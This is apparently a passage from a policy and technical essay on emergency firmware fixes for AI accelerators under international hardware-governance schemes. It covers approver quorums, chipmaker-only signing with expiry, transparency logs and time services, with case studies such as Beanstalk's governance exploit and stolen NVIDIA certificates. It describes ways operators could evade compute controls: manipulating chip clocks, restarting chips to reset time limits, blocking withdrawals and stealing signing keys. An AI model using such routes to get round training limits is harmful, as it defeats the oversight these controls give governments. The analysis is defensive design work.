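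The reviewers would first run the chipmaker's attack on the test chips, against the old firmware to confirm that it works and then against the new firmware to confirm that it fails. They would also try to exceed the training limit and to install firmware without the right signatures. Finally, they would run ordinary training jobs for as long as they could, although they would miss a fault that appears only after a week of use.

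An urgent fix can be hard to test. In 2020, Georgia officials testing the state's touchscreen voting machines found that a column of Senate candidates sometimes vanished from the screen. On 25 September the state told its counties to stop testing. The manufacturer, Dominion, wrote a fix, a laboratory called Pro V&V approved it by the 29th, and the state sent it to all 159 counties the next day. According to the federal court's order in *Curling et al v. Raffensperger et al* (2020), the laboratory reproduced the fault on a mock database and showed that the new software fixed it there, but could not reproduce it on the county database where it first appeared. The court therefore saw no indication that the laboratory had identified the root cause.

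The machines were already running the change when the EAC approved it. The laboratory sent its report to the EAC on 2 October and Dominion filed its request on 5 October, according to *State Defendants' Response to the Court's Order* (Russo, Belinfante, Miller and colleagues, 2020). The counties finished installing the software that day. The EAC approved it in a single sentence on 9 October. The EAC's manual required written approval before installation, but the EAC could not enforce this, and the state argued that state law did not require it. On PBS's *Will Georgia's new voting machines solve election problems or make them worse*, the computer scientist J. Alex Halderman, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, worried that such a late change could cause worse problems on election day.

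If the machines had needed the EAC's signature, the counties could not have started before 9 October. Installation took about five days, so they would have finished around 14 October, two days after early voting began. Dominion could have avoided most of that delay by sending the EAC its request when it sent the laboratory the code.

A 24-hour deadline also requires people who can start immediately. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least five people once holidays and illness are included. If each of five approvers wanted two reviewers on duty at all times, they would need about 50 people in total for perhaps a few emergencies a year. It would be cheaper to keep reviewers on call at home and let them work on routine releases the rest of the time.

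The people who hold the signing keys have to be reachable too. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Members* tells members to keep a separate hardware device for council signatures, spread themselves across time zones and take part in drills. A government's reviewers will mostly live in one time zone, so the government would need a night rota. It would also have to let a duty officer sign without asking a minister, at least for releases that leave the governance module unchanged. Otherwise, an approver could easily finish its review in ten hours and then spend two days looking for someone with the authority to sign.

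### How much AI could shorten the checks

AI would save the most time on reading and on writing tests. Reviewers could check a repair using the method from the *Patch-to-PoC* experiment, in which an agent used Linux fixes to work out how to cause crashes. An agent would build attacks from the patch, the reviewers would confirm that these work on the old firmware, and the agent would then look for variations that still work on the new firmware. This check might have caught the incomplete SharePoint and PHP fixes.

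Relying on AI to detect sabotage is harder. A dishonest chipmaker could run the same models on its own release first and rewrite the code until none of them flagged it. If all five approvers used one company's model, they would also miss the same problems, and their five signatures would represent little more than one review. Each approver should probably choose its own models and keep the instructions it gives them secret. Human reviewers would still have to check whatever the models flagged, so a model that flagged 200 lines out of 300 would save them little time.

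Mathematical proofs would reduce the need to trust the models. The chipmaker could have an AI model write a proof that the changed code never writes to the governance module's memory, and each approver could check the proof with a small program it trusts, so it would not matter who or what wrote the proof. Writing such proofs used to be far too slow for emergencies. The original proof for seL4, an open-source operating-system kernel that Aarne and Petrie suggest as a possible building block, took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI models have since become much better at writing these proofs. Someone still has to state correctly what the code must never do, but this can be done before an emergency.

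AI would do little to shorten the other items in the timetable. A six-hour test job would still take six hours, and a government that distrusts the chipmaker may want a person to answer for the decision. If AI cut the reading from ten hours to one, testing would still run until hour 20. The approvers would then have to test less to bring the deadline forward.

### How many approvers must sign

In the earlier example, each of five approvers has an independent 90% chance of signing within a day. All five sign in that time with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. Exactly four sign with probability 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 33%, because any one of the five could be the one missing. Exactly three sign with probability 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1², or 7%. At least four therefore sign within a day in 92% of cases, and at least three in 99%.

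The same calculation gives the availability each of the five approvers needs for a 99% chance of reaching a quorum. Each must be ready about 90% of the time for a quorum of three, and about 97% for a quorum of four. If all five must sign, the figure is 99.8%, which allows each approver to miss one emergency in 500, and few government offices are that reliable overnight.

These figures assume that approvers miss deadlines by chance, for example because a reviewer has flu. But refusals by states often have a common cause. Allies consult each other and may refuse together. If one approver finds a suspicious line of code, the others will probably hesitate too.

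The effect is easy to calculate when approvers always act together. Every approver still has the 90% chance in each column below, but in the last two columns some of them form a bloc that signs together or not at all.

| Quorum | All independent | Two act as a bloc | Three act as a bloc |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 66% | 73% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 87% | 89% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 97% | 90% |

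Blocs make unanimity easier because fewer separate decisions are needed, but they remove most of the benefit of a small quorum. With a bloc of three, reducing the quorum from four to three raises the chance of success by only one percentage point, and the bloc can then countersign without anyone else. Giving a large state several votes would not add independent judgement. Aarne and Petrie expect each state to press its representatives to vote together.

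The worst case is an attack by one of the approvers. A state whose intelligence service is using the flaw to read a rival's data has a good reason to delay the fix. Its chance of signing could be far below 90% in the emergencies that matter most, so a fast track should work even if any one approver doesn't sign.

Requiring approval from four of the five states is probably the best compromise. No single state can block a fix, and a malicious release would need the chipmaker and four approvers. Four states could outvote the fifth, but the governance module stays unchanged, which limits what they could do to that state, and it can object again in the full review afterwards.

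### Silence and refusal

A chip that counts signatures cannot distinguish an approver that objects from one that has not responded, so silence counts as rejection unless the designers arrange otherwise. The EAC's waiver works the same way, since a manufacturer that has received no reply has no waiver. This rule prevents accidental approval, but it also lets an approver block a fix without admitting it, by reporting a broken phone line or asking for another day.

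If silence counted as consent, an approver would have to object openly to stop a release. To implement this rule, each approver could leave a second key with the oversight body, locked in a tamper-resistant device. The device would record when the approver received the request and sign on the approver's behalf after 24 hours unless a signed objection had arrived. The designers could not rely on the chip itself to wait for objections, because its owner controls which messages reach it and could withhold an objection.

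This creates a new kind of attack, in which someone who wants a bad release approved could cut an approver's communications for a day. Requiring the approver to confirm that it had received the request would prevent this, but the approver could then block a fix by never confirming. A better safeguard is to require a minimum number of real signatures as well.

Suppose each approver signs in 90% of cases, stays silent in 8% and refuses in 2%, where the figures are again invented and the approvers independent. If all five must sign, the fix succeeds in 59% of cases. If silence counts as consent and any refusal blocks the release, it succeeds in 90.4%. Also requiring at least three actual signatures lowers this only to 90.0%. Most of the delay in this example comes from approvers with no objection, and counting silence as consent can remove that part.

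Extra time also helps when an approver has not responded. If each approver that missed the first day had a 90% chance of signing on the second, all five would have signed within 48 hours in 95% of cases. An extra day is unlikely to change the mind of an approver that has deliberately refused.

The approvers could agree that anyone who refuses to sign must identify the line of code, test or missing evidence it objects to. The chipmaker could then correct a real mistake, although it would have to collect new signatures. A government determined to refuse can always find something to object to, but a record of its objections would let the other approvers see whether any were justified.

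### When an approver holds out for concessions

An approver can profit from refusing to sign, a problem Aarne and Petrie describe for ordinary rule changes. Their basic scheme requires unanimity and makes each version expire, so every chip locks down if the approvers cannot agree on the next version in time. Any approver could therefore extract concessions by threatening to refuse. They worry most about a state that has found a way around the controls on its own chips, because it could refuse to sign and disable its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

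The proposed remedy is to let a smaller group of approvers extend the current version's lifetime. This could be a majority, or even a single approver. The chips would then keep running under the old rules while negotiations continue, which gives the approver that refused much less leverage.

If extending a version takes only a small quorum, one state could secretly extend the old version after everyone had agreed to stricter rules, and keep using it in some of its data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips prove which version they are running, but a state could claim that any chips it left out had been lost in transit. They also suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that no approver could sign two conflicting versions. A larger quorum for extensions would also help, but would make it easier for a few approvers to block one. With three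 approvers and a majority rule, two could act together to make demands of the third.

An extension doesn't help if the current version is under attack, because it only keeps the flawed code running. The other approvers can extend it and stay exposed, let it expire and lose the use of their chips, or give the holdout what it wants. The scheme allows a restrictive baseline, under which expired chips could still run small computations, but they would remain open to attack if the baseline firmware contained the same flaw.

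Suppose a holdout delays a fix for ten days and a rival has 10,000 affected chips. If the rival keeps using them, it accepts 100,000 chip-days of exposure. If it switches them off and could have rented them out for $2 an hour each, it loses $4.8 million in rent. The holdout can ask for anything the rival would find less painful than either. It will ask for more if its own data centres mostly run another company's chips, because the delay barely affects it.

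Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto, on the grounds that AI development affects everyone and should perhaps continue only with every major party's consent. This argument is coherent for a new training limit but much less convincing for a patch that fixes a memory bug.

The argument for extensions suggests a better way to handle urgent fixes. A smaller group can safely extend the old version because an extension changes no rules. Neither does a repair that leaves the governance module identical, provided reviewers have checked that the rest of the release cannot interfere with that module. The same four of five approvers could therefore be allowed to extend the current version or replace it with a repaired one.

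They should also be able to extend the repaired version. If an emergency release expired after 30 days and only a unanimous vote could renew it, a state that was outvoted the first time could block the renewal a month later. Once the repaired version was running, an extension would work as Aarne and Petrie intended, because it would keep the fix in place. But two approvers acting together could still block a quorum of four, even before the fix had reached any chips.

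## Letting the chipmaker sign alone for a limited time

A fast track takes a day, during which attackers can do a lot of damage, and it fails if too many approvers refuse to sign. As a last resort, chips could accept a release that only the chipmaker has signed, which is called chipmaker-only signing. The approvers would do the full review while the fix was running, then either ratify the release by countersigning it or reject it. This preserves joint control only if chips stop accepting the release when the approvers don't ratify it in time.

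A chip can check signatures, hashes and dates, but not whether an emergency is real, so the approvers have to define the permission in advance using things the chip can check. The emergency release must also be unable to change the code that makes these checks, because otherwise the chipmaker could delete the expiry check in the same release. That code could be stored in read-only memory or in the governance module. Today's accelerators would not meet this requirement, since they run any firmware the chipmaker signs.

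### What the chip would check

The chipmaker would need a separate key for emergencies, because it puts its ordinary signature on every release it submits for countersignature, including those the approvers later reject. If that signature were enough in an emergency, an operator could install a rejected release by presenting it as an urgent fix.

OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, already has most of the features needed to let a chipmaker sign alone for a limited time. Like Caliptra, it can cancel one key without affecting the others. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* describes how a signer can also tie a signature to a single device. The chip reads its own identity from hardware and includes it in the hash, so a signature made for another device fails. A chipmaker could use this to try an emergency release on a hundred servers before signing it for the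 rest.

The function below extends `verify_firmware_update`, Petrie and Aarne's k-of-n check, which returns "true" once enough approvers have signed. The limits of 30 days and ten versions are illustrative.

```python
def check_release(release, chip):
    if release.version < chip.minimum_version:
        return "reject"

    # Ordinary route: the chipmaker and k of n approvers
    if (signed_by(release, chip.chipmaker_key)
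            and verify_firmware_update(release.file, release.signatures,

chip.approvers, chip.k)):
        return "countersigned"

    # Emergency route: the chipmaker alone
    logged_at = check_log_proof(release, chip.witnesses)
    if (signed_by(release, chip.emergency_key)
            and logged_at is not None
            and release.expires <= logged_at + 30 * DAY
            and chip.latest_possible_time() < release.expires
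            and release.emergency_number <= chip.emergency_limit
            and release.version <= chip.version + 10
            and sha256(release.governance_module) == chip.governance_hash):
        return "emergency"

    return "reject"
```

The chip would run this function when someone installs a release, at every start-up, and perhaps once an hour in between. An emergency release has to meet all seven conditions each time:

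- The emergency key has signed it.
- It comes with proof of an entry in a public log. The proof includes the time of the entry, and independent witnesses have signed it.
- It expires no more than 30 days after that time. The chip can compare the two dates without a clock of its own.
- The expiry date has not passed. For this the chip does need to know the time.
- Its emergency number is within the limit that the approvers last set.
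- Its version number is not far above the current one. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for secure software updates, calls the attack this prevents a "fast-forward". If a release carried an enormous version number and chips adopted that as their minimum, they would reject every later release as too old.
- Its governance module has the same hash as the one in the last countersigned release, as on the fast track. This matters more here, because nobody outside the company has read the rest of the code.

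The emergency number limits how many emergency releases the chipmaker can issue in a row without the approvers. Each time the approvers countersign a release, they raise the limit to two above the last number used. If they countersign emergency release 6, chips will accept numbers 7 and 8 but not 9. Without a cap, the chipmaker could issue a new release on day 29 of each month and never need the approvers again.

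A cap of one release would be too strict, since the fixes for SharePoint, PHP and Drupal all needed a second repair. With a cap of two, the chipmaker could act alone for about 60 days. A stricter design would make the second release expire on the same day as the first, but that would leave little time if a mistake in the first turned up late.

The function determines whether a chip may install the release, but it does not force anyone to install it. This is a useful safeguard because a state that distrusts the chipmaker can leave its chips on the old firmware and isolate them until the review ends. A chipmaker that could also force installation would have far more power over foreign data centres.

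The chip must also be able to stop trusting a stolen emergency key. Uptane, a version of TUF for the computers in cars, allows small components to check only one signature, but according to its deployment guide, they then have no truly secure way to invalidate a key. An accelerator has enough processing power to do the full check.

### Updates that expire, and how a chip can tell the time

The expiry date comes from the flexHEG design, in which each update sets its own lifetime and chips lock down when that lifetime ends. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state could delay installing a stricter update until everyone else has installed it, and would then be the only one still able to break the new rule.

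Under an early specification of The Update Framework (TUF), a computer abandons an update if the signed information about it has expired, but keeps running the software it already has. An emergency release would need the flexHEG kind of expiry, which applies to code that is already running.

An emergency release can outlast the current rules. Suppose the rules expire after 90 days and the chipmaker issues an emergency release on day 80. If the rules' expiry date is in the governance module, the release cannot change it, and chips stop on day 90 unless the approvers extend the rules. This inconveniences operators, but it prevents the chipmaker from using a patch to postpone new rules.

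Either kind of expiry depends on the chip's clock being accurate, but the operator controls the chip's power and network connection. According to Uptane, a car component whose clock is too far ahead rejects valid updates as expired, and one whose clock is too far behind can accept old updates from an attacker. On an accelerator, an operator could slow the clock to keep an emergency release running past its expiry, and a saboteur could speed it up to shut down a data centre.

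One alternative to a clock is to count the chip's own cycles. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes chips that work only with a licence from a regulator. Each licence is for one chip and a set number of clock cycles, and the chip halts when it has used them up. The paper's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last almost seven days on a chip running at 1.7 GHz.

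A cycle counter stops when the chip is off. Petrie and Aarne point out that an operator could secretly leave a chip unused to save up time. An emergency release with 30 days' worth of cycles would last 90 days on a chip that ran one day in three.

Restarts are a worse problem. In Petrie's design, a chip loses the rest of its allowance when it powers off, which is safe because it only hurts the owner. But if powering off also erased the record of how long a chip had run an emergency release, an operator could restart it every 29 days and run the release indefinitely. The chip therefore has to record that time somewhere the operator cannot rewrite.

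Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because the operator can copy its contents and restore them later. Fuses would avoid this problem, but Petrie estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. If the chip burned one bit a day, 100 bits would cover three 30-day emergencies.

The chip can instead ask for the time:

1. At start-up, it generates a random number and gives it to the operator.
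2. The operator sends the number to a time service, which signs it together with the current time.
3. The chip checks the signature and the number. An old answer would contain the wrong number.
4. The chip adds the time that has passed since it asked, according to its cycle counter. The result is the latest time it could possibly be, so the operator gains nothing by holding back the answer.

Uptane's reference design works this way up to step 3. Its time server signs the time along with a token from each component in the car. Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0* states that a component must receive a fairly recent time as soon as it powers on. Petrie suggests a similar exchange, with a new request to the regulator at every start-up, for chips that have no secure place to record used licences.

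Some data centres have no outside connection. Petrie and Aarne note that licences can arrive by any channel, and suggest data diodes, which let data in but not out. A diode would work for licences but stop the random number from leaving. Someone would have to carry the requests out on a storage device, or the site would have to rely on a cycle counter and accept that operators could stretch the 30 days.

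A chip running an emergency release would have to refuse to start if it got no answer from the time service, because otherwise operators could evade the time limit by disconnecting the chip. If one country ran the only time service, it could disable everyone else's chips by not answering, so the service should require signatures from several independent parties.

### Proof that the release is public

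A transparency log is a public list of releases that nobody can edit unnoticed. If chips required proof of a log entry, the chipmaker could not make a special version for one customer without leaving a public record. The approvers would know that the release existed, although the log would not show whether it was safe.

Most such logs use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries in pairs until a single hash remains. Google (2023) describes the two proofs that this allows. An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log, and it needs only about 20 hashes for a log with a million entries. A consistency proof shows that the log has grown without changes to its old entries.

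A dishonest log operator could still keep two logs and show them to different people. Witnesses make this harder by checking that the log is consistent with what they saw before and then signing its current top hash. If the chip requires signatures from enough witnesses, an attacker would have to show the hidden log to those witnesses too.

Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) tested how fast a large group of witnesses could sign together in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*. Their system, CoSi, arranges the witnesses in a tree and combines their signatures into one, usually under 100 bytes. With 8,192 simulated witnesses and a 200-millisecond round-trip delay between them, signing took slightly over two seconds on average and never more than three. Collecting the signatures one by one became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. The combined signature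 also records which witnesses were missing, and a client can check it without a network connection, which would suit an isolated data centre.

CoSi is fast because the witnesses are computers making simple checks. They can, for example, refuse to sign a second file with the same version number. The cap on emergency releases depends on a check like this, because otherwise the chipmaker could sign several different files and give them all the same number. Witnesses can also run the time service. Syta and colleagues built one that collected requests from many clients and answered them all with one signature every ten seconds, so a data centre could send requests from thousands of chips together.

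*CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) adds a check on the code itself. Several developers first sign a release. Some of the witnesses then compile the source code and confirm that it produces the same binary before the group signs the release and adds it to the log. Companies could show their source code to these witnesses alone, under confidentiality agreements.

The process took an average of five minutes per release for packages from the Linux distribution Debian, and nearly all of that time was spent compiling. Checking and signing a summary of the whole collection of about 52,000 packages took a witness 20 seconds of computing time. But of the 127 packages that Nikitin and colleagues tried to rebuild, 20 did not match Debian's published hash. If rebuilt accelerator firmware also failed to match, the witnesses would reject an urgent fix for a harmless reason.

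CHAINIAC guarantees a single history only if fewer than a third of the witnesses are dishonest or broken. With 15 witnesses it can tolerate four, so the chip should require 11 signatures. Two conflicting logs with 11 signatures each would share at least seven witnesses. At most four of those could be dishonest or broken, so at least three honest, working witnesses would have to sign both logs, which they would refuse to do.

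If five of the 15 witnesses went offline, no emergency release could get through. Approvers that ran five witnesses between them could block the emergency route as easily as the ordinary one. Universities, cloud companies and security firms in several countries should probably run most of the witnesses.

Google has logged the factory software of its Pixel phones since October 2021 and began logging its Android apps in May 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). In its announcement, *Evolving Verifiable Trust*, Google explains that a signature is not enough because a thief with the signing key, a dishonest employee or a mix-up with an internal test build can produce a correctly signed file that Google never meant to release. If a Google app from after 1 May 2026 is missing from the log, users can assume that Google did not mean to release it.

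The phone does not enforce this by itself, though. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* instructs the owner to connect the phone to a computer and run a checking tool. This deters secret releases because a few suspicious owners could expose one. It would be too weak for accelerators, whose owners might themselves want a secret release.

ArmoredWitness, a small open-source device that acts as a witness for other logs, is much closer to what an accelerator would need. It will not run its own firmware without proof of a log entry. According to ArmoredWitness' *Transparency*, the device verifies the log's signature, confirms that the entry leads to the log's top hash, and compares the firmware's hash with the one in the entry. The proof is stored beside the firmware, so the device can repeat these checks at every start-up without a connection.

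It also keeps the highest version number it has run in a block of flash memory designed so that nobody can restore old contents. An accelerator could use a similar block to record how long it has run an emergency release, which would avoid the shortage of fuses.

Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that volunteers around the world run 15 of these devices, all from one team at Google. The deployment is tiny, but it shows that firmware can require a log entry before it starts. Barisani's *Implementing transparency in UEFI boot managers* describes work on similar checks that run on ordinary computers before the operating system loads. No accelerator is known to have such checks.

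Logging an emergency release would delay it by seconds, or by minutes if witnesses also compiled the code. The log entry could reveal the flaw too early, since Chainguard reportedly found a flaw from little more than the name PHP. The chipmaker should therefore log only a hash at first, then publish the release as soon as the witnesses have signed.

### Ratifying the release

The approvers need a deadline that leaves time to replace the release if they find something wrong with it. In the earlier example, an operator that updates 5% of its servers a day needs 20 days to finish. If emergency releases expire after 30 days, the approvers therefore have about ten days to decide:

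1. On day 0, the chipmaker signs the release with the emergency key, logs it and sends it to operators. At the same time it gives the approvers' reviewers the source code and its evidence that the emergency is real.
2. By day 1, the reviewers have compiled the source code and compared the result with the log entry. If the two differ, they tell operators at once.
3. By day 7, they have finished the same reading and tests as on the fast track, but with more time for each. They have also checked whether the emergency justified skipping the countersignature.
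4. On day 10, each approver publishes a signed decision, with specific objections if it refuses, as on the fast track.
5. If enough approvers agree, they countersign the file that is already running. Operators pass the new signatures to their chips, and the next time `check_release` runs, it returns "countersigned".
6. If the approvers want changes, the chipmaker sends a corrected version through the fast track and operators install it by day 30.

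Step 5 takes little work because the file has not changed. The operator only has to deliver a few kilobytes of signatures and doesn't need to drain any servers. But if the approvers want even a small correction, every chip needs a new installation. If writing and countersigning the correction takes three days, our operator will still have 15% of its chips on the unratified release when that release expires. Approvers should therefore leave cosmetic corrections for the next ordinary release.

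The remedy for a bad release depends on what is wrong with it. If it crashes chips or leaves part of the flaw open, the chipmaker can use its second emergency release to fix the problem. If the reviewers find that it weakens a rule, they need to have it removed from the chips before day 30, and the operators may not want to help.

An operator could withhold the news. TUF calls this a freeze attack, in which someone keeps showing a computer old information so that it never learns of anything newer. TUF's defence is to sign the latest information again at regular intervals, so that a computer that stops receiving new signatures can suspect a problem. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these "heartbeats" by far the most controversial part of TUF, because they add a lot of work to stop a fairly narrow attack.

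Regular time checks would probably be worthwhile for an emergency release. In CHAINIAC, the witnesses sign a statement at least once an hour that contains the time and the hash of the latest release. The time service for accelerators could likewise include a list of withdrawn releases in every response. If chips on emergency firmware had to request the time every three days, a withdrawal would reach all of them within three days.

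Withdrawal cannot undo what a chip has already done. If an operator used a weakened rule to finish a forbidden training run on day 5, it would keep the model. The approvers could then only investigate, cancel the emergency key through an ordinary update and impose any penalties the treaty provides.

### What happens if ratification fails

The approvers who blocked the fast track may well block ratification too. In that case, chipmaker-only signing keeps the chips patched during a month of negotiations, but the approvers still have their veto. The designers have to choose in advance what the chips will do on day 30 if the patch is still unratified.

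The table shows who pays if the stalemate then lasts another ten days. It reuses the earlier example of 10,000 chips at $2 an hour and assumes half the work could continue in a restricted mode.

| What the chip does | Who bears the cost | Size of the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops | Operators and their customers | $4.8 million in lost rent |
| Runs in a restricted mode | Mostly those training large models | $2.4 million in lost rent |
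| Returns to the vulnerable version | Operators and customers with data on the chips | 100,000 chip-days open to attack |
| Keeps the unratified release | States that rely on the rules | 100,000 chip-days on firmware that only the chipmaker has approved |

Making the chips stop when the chipmaker's temporary approval expires protects the rules best, because the chipmaker gains nothing lasting by acting alone. It also helps a hostile approver most, because that approver can shut down a rival's data centres by withholding its signature for a month. An operator that expected this might decide not to install the emergency fix and risk an attack instead.

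Returning to the old version is hard to defend. By day 30, attackers have had a month to compare the two versions and find the flaw, so the chips would be in more danger than before the fix. Chips that block older versions, as Nvidia's H100 can, cannot go back once their minimum version has been raised.

If chips keep running a release that wasn't ratified by the deadline, nobody loses any computing time. But the deadline then has no effect, and the chipmaker can change any firmware outside the governance module without ever getting the approvers' consent. A chipmaker's government would be tempted to help ratification fail.

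That leaves a restricted mode, such as the baseline that Aarne and Petrie would let expired chips run. They expect such a mode to be technically very challenging in early versions. They also say the limit is hard to choose, because a generous one weakens the agreement and a strict one is almost the same as stopping the chips.

They also warn that if someone finds a vulnerability in a fixed fallback version, nobody can patch it without the users' cooperation. The fallback exists to guarantee that users can always run something, so the approvers cannot revoke it. A user who wanted to exploit the vulnerability could keep running the fallback indefinitely.

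Making the restriction a setting instead of a separate firmware version would be safer. The governance module could contain a second, lower training limit that the approvers had countersigned in advance. On day 30, the chip would keep the repaired firmware and switch to the lower limit. Customers could still run existing AI models, which mostly requires small groups of chips, but large training runs would have to wait. A hostile approver could still slow its rivals down, but it could not switch off their chips or make them vulnerable to attack again.

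This works if the approvers have merely failed to agree. If reviewers have found code that interferes with the governance module, the lower limit may also fail, and the chips should stop. A shutdown could require a majority of the approvers to sign a rejection and publish a test that anyone with the firmware can repeat. A majority could still invent a reason to disable one state's chips, but it would have to act publicly and provide evidence that the state's own engineers could check.

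## How an emergency channel turns into a bypass

A chip cannot check whether an emergency is real, so a chipmaker can misuse an emergency channel without breaking any rule the chip enforces. Others can also take over the channel by winning the approvers' vote, stealing a key or ordering the chipmaker to sign.

### Exceptions that widen

An exception can grow without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose attackers might exploit a flaw next month and the ordinary review takes three weeks, so the chipmaker's engineers label the fix urgent. They also include a correction for an overheating problem, because testing one release takes less work than testing two. The approvers ratify the release because both changes are harmless, and the engineers do the same next time.

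An update can also add something that works against the owner. In September 2016, some HP office printers began rejecting ink cartridges made by other companies. HP had added the restriction in a firmware update and called it "dynamic security". After complaints, HP apologised for how it had communicated the change and offered owners firmware without the restriction. The printers had accepted the update because HP had signed it, and no one outside HP had to approve it.

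Temporary permissions can last for decades if people keep renewing them. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) compares emergency powers in cryptocurrency systems with those of states, and cites Israel, which has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948. Israeli legal provisions may depend on the declaration, so letting it lapse could cause problems even in a year without an emergency. Something similar could happen on accelerators. If customers adapted their software to a feature in an emergency release, refusing to ratify the release would break their workloads, and the approvers would be under pressure to let the feature stay.

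The usual safeguard is to limit what an emergency measure may do. Elem and Talmon list principles from Poland's constitutional framework: emergency measures are a last resort, officials have only the powers that the law names, and each measure must be proportionate and aim to restore normal conditions. For firmware, this would mean that an emergency release contains only the fix.

Reviewers would find that rule hard to enforce after the fact. If they objected to the overheating correction, every chip would need a new installation, so most reviewers would probably let a harmless extra through, which is how the habit of bundling extras into emergency releases starts. They could instead ratify the release but count the extra against the chipmaker in the yearly audit.

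### A borrowed majority at Beanstalk

Beanstalk is a cryptocurrency project that issues a coin intended to be worth one dollar. In 2022, people who deposited money in it received votes on changes to its code. An emergency clause let a proposal take effect once it had been public for 24 hours and had two-thirds of the votes.

On 17 April 2022, an attacker used the clause to pass a proposal, submitted a day earlier, that handed over the project's funds. To get the votes, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction, and deposited the money. This gave the proposal more than 78% of the vote. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the total loss at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. Judging by the repayments CertiK lists, the fee for the loan was about $900,000.

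*Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the developers, Beanstalk Farms, puts the theft at about $77 million, excluding Beanstalk's own assets. The money was already gone when the developers shut off voting and paused the project.

Beanstalk's vote-counting rule failed because it counted deposits at the moment of the decision, including money that had arrived seconds earlier. The Paypers' *Beanstalk reports USD 182 mln attack* quotes a summary in which the project's leaders acknowledged that the count had no protection against flash loans.

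The code for the emergency clause checked that the proposal had started but not yet run, that 24 hours had passed, that the proposal had not expired, and that it had enough votes. None of these checks tested whether there was an emergency, so anyone with a large majority could use the clause as a faster route. The 24-hour wait presumably existed so that others could object, but the malicious proposal was public all day and nobody stopped it. A fast track with a 24-hour deadline would be equally weak if the approvers' reviewers did not read the code.

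Beanstalk's auditor, Omniscia, concluded that the code in use differed from the code it had audited. The developers rejected that account, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*. Firmware approvers could settle such a dispute in minutes by compiling the firmware themselves and comparing the result with the file they sign.

An attacker can't borrow states' votes the way a flash loan lets someone borrow voting tokens, but a powerful state could offer three smaller approvers a trade deal in return for one day's signatures. Control of several approvals could also shift at once, for example if a bloc that shares a key replaced its representative. The oversight body could reduce this risk by fixing the list of approvers before an emergency starts and forbidding emergency releases from changing it. This would stop anyone from adding friendly approvers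 during the emergency, though it would not prevent bribery.

Beanstalk adopted a similar safeguard. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Community Multisig* (2022) bases votes on what people held when the proposal was made and requires five of seven signers to carry out the result. The signers first check that each proposal does what its description claims. An attacker would now have to corrupt or rob five people instead of borrowing $1 billion, which is probably harder. But Beanstalk's *BCM Process* lets the signers install emergency fixes without a vote, as long as they give public notice, so they have more power in an emergency than the voters do.

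Narrower powers would limit the damage if someone captured the signers. Elem and Talmon report that the emergency committee at Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, can stop certain payouts of Curve's own tokens but cannot freeze customers' deposits or withdrawals. The ban on changing the governance module similarly limits the damage on an accelerator, provided that firmware outside the module cannot interfere with it.

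### Stolen keys and deceived signers

In February 2022, a group called LAPSUS$ stole data from NVIDIA. The group threatened to publish the data unless NVIDIA removed the cryptocurrency mining limits from its RTX 30 graphics cards, according to Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security*. People who wanted to escape a training limit would likewise want to remove a restriction that a chipmaker had built into its product.

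The leaked Nvidia data included two certificates for signing Windows software. They had expired in 2014 and 2018, but malware signed with them appeared one day after the leak, according to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022). The certificates were for host software, so a GPU would not have accepted new firmware signed with them.

Two exceptions kept the expired certificates usable. Windows accepts drivers signed with expired certificates so that old hardware keeps working. A stricter check in newer systems should have rejected these drivers, but Microsoft had exempted certificates created before 29 July 2015, and one of NVIDIA's met that cutoff by two days. Microsoft could have blocked both certificates, but doing so would have risked blocking genuine NVIDIA drivers too.

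Microsoft closed the old signing programme in 2021 but continued to trust drivers signed under it by default until April 2026 (Microsoft, *The Windows Driver Policy*), four years after the NVIDIA leak. Each Windows 11 computer first monitors which drivers it loads for at least 100 hours and three restarts (Waxman, 2026, *Advancing Windows driver security*). If it loads one that the new policy would block, the trial period starts again. This avoids breaking old equipment, but the old exception therefore lasts longest on the computers that still use it.

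An oversight body would face the same choice if someone stole the chipmaker's emergency key. Cancelling the key would require an update on every chip, and operators might be running legitimate emergency fixes that depended on it. The log and the expiry date would limit what the thief could do in the meantime. Besides theft, Petrie raises the danger that an employee could put malicious code into a genuine release. The log would not expose the employee, because the entry would look normal.

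Windows drivers are also the closest thing to a test of countersignatures. A hardware maker submits a driver under its own certificate, and Microsoft adds a second signature if the driver qualifies. Brandt's *Microsoft Revokes Malicious Drivers in Patch Tuesday Culling* reports that the security company Sophos found 133 malicious drivers, 100 of which Microsoft had signed. Of the drivers Microsoft signed, 68 disabled security software and 32 were rootkits, programs that hide on a computer and give an attacker control.

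Attackers used developer accounts to submit the drivers, and Microsoft signed them with its own key, which had not been stolen. Exclusive Networks' *I Solemnly Swear My Driver Is Up to No Good* traces the problem to attestation signing, in which Microsoft relied on certificate issuers to verify the developer's identity. The issuers did not check the drivers. Much less checking took place than two seemingly independent signatures suggested. Approvers of an emergency patch would make the same mistake if they assumed that the others had read the code.

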